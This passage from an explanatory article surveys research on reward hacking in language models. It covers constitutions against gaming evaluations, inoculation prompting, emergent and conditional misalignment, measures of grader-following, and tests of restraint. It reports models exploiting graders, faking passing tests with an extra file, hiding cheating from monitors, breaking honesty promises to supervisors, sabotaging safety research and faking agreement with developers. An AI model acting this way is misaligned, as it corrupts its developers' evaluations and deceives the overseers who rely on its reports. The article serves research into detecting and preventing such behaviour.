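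Developers can also teach a model rules before this kind of training, instead of relying on it to infer them from patches. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained them in coding environments that rewarded exploits. The same training raised the exploit rate of the original model, which had not learned the constitution, from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding tasks. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to exploit these tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it.

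On short writing tasks unlike the training environments, the models with a constitution still exploited the scoring less often than the original model. But in the coding tests, monitors caught a smaller share of their exploits. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference. These are small models, and a larger one might follow its rules for longer, but the results agree with the selection argument that training weakens restraint if restraint lowers reward. More generally, penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

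### Inoculation prompting

If developers can't find every flaw in a training environment, they can still try to control what a model learns from exploiting one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Their experiments trained models on examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the same year:

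1. The developer adds a line to the training instructions that says exploiting the grader is acceptable in this environment.
2. The model trains as usual, and training rewards it when an exploit succeeds.
3. The developer leaves the line out when using the finished model.

Adding a line to the instructions that allows the exploit is meant to change what the model learns from the reward. If training rewards a model for doing something it treats as forbidden, the model may become more likely to do other forbidden things. Rewarding an exploit that the instructions allow does not teach this. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others *emergent misalignment*. With the extra line, the models still exploited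 the grader, but the wider misconduct did not follow.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this result with a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to exploit the tests eventually did so in nearly every run. The researchers averaged ten measures of misconduct, such as framing a colleague for a legal violation. Models that exploited the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without inoculation, while inoculated ones scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

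Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view even in debate, but after learning to exploit the tests it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. A model's stated views about exploits may therefore poorly predict how later training will change it.

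Inoculation can also make the exploit depend on the extra line. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that exploited a grader in nearly 100% of training runs while their instructions mentioned the loophole. Once the researchers removed that text, the models almost stopped exploiting it. However, a model that exploits the grader that often gets little practice at the real task, so it can fail to learn much of the skill developers were trying to teach.

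Results have been inconsistent. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises later work as showing that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic has reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the remaining gaps matter in practice.

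The misconduct can return when an instruction resembles the one used in training, and this is the most worrying gap. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. With the same instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

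Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour. In another of their experiments, the researchers trained the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling it *never* to adopt one then often brought back the persona they had tried to suppress. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect for a made-up token that was supposed to confine the bad behaviour. A later instruction not to exploit the grader could conceivably trigger exploits too, since it shares many words with the line that allowed them.

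### Following the grader or the user

A model that optimises for helping the user behaves the same as one that optimises for a high score as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

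Let *R*₁ be how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader rewards it and the other party doesn't want it. Let *R*₂ be how often it shows the same behaviour when it believes the opposite about both. The gap *R*₁ − *R*₂ is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other party.

The researchers applied this to saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. It did so 9% of the time when it believed the reverse, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. In a separate comparison, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward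 hack increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

These results are relevant to Turner's claim that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward, but they don't refute it, because a model might follow the grader for some other reason, such as to avoid being changed by training. They show that behaviour can come to depend heavily on a model's beliefs about what earns reward. Restraint based on such a belief may disappear when the belief changes. The o3 versions had no safety training, so their figures are weak evidence of how often released models behave this way.

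### Restraint or familiar tests

Exploit rates have fallen in several recent models. The models may have acquired a general reluctance to exploit, or they may have learned to avoid particular exploits in settings that resemble their training and evaluations. Either would produce the same low rate on a familiar test.

One way to tell them apart is to offer an exploit in an unfamiliar form. Hu and colleagues gave models a library of a teammate's solutions that had passed the grader. Some contained an exploit the teammate had learned in training, an extra file that made failed tests appear to have passed. The models then had to solve new problems. When shown ten solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the solutions came from teammates that had not learned to exploit the grader, all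 four models stayed close to zero, so a test without the bad examples would have made them look equally restrained.

Reviewing code before submission reduced the number of exploits, though separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

GPT-5.5 passed this test but tried to cheat on 21.7% of Dreadnode's puzzles when nobody had told it not to. Perhaps it avoids faking test results but more readily looks up published answers. That restraint would be real but narrower than a low cheating rate on either test suggests.

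A developer can also test a model's restraint by changing what it believes about the grader. General restraint should hold even if the model thinks that exploits earn reward and that nobody will object. Telling the model this may not work, because it may recognise the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Training the belief into the model beforehand is meant to avoid this.

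Tasks with no honest solution provide another check. A restrained agent should report the fault or accept failure, as most of the models in Gomez's experiment did when they had a reporting tool and a clear policy. Further training in a flawed environment shows how long restraint lasts under pressure, but it is less useful for telling the two readings apart, because even a general reluctance might eventually disappear.

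So far, the evidence favours the narrower reading for several models, since a change of setting or a few bad examples sharply raised their exploit rates. It doesn't rule out general restraint in the newest models, most of which haven't been tested this way. Six models never tried to cheat under Dreadnode's severe instruction, but each faced only 23 puzzles, and a model that cheats 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 23 without an attempt. To rule out a cheating rate above 1% with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 clean runs on tasks unlike those in the model's training.
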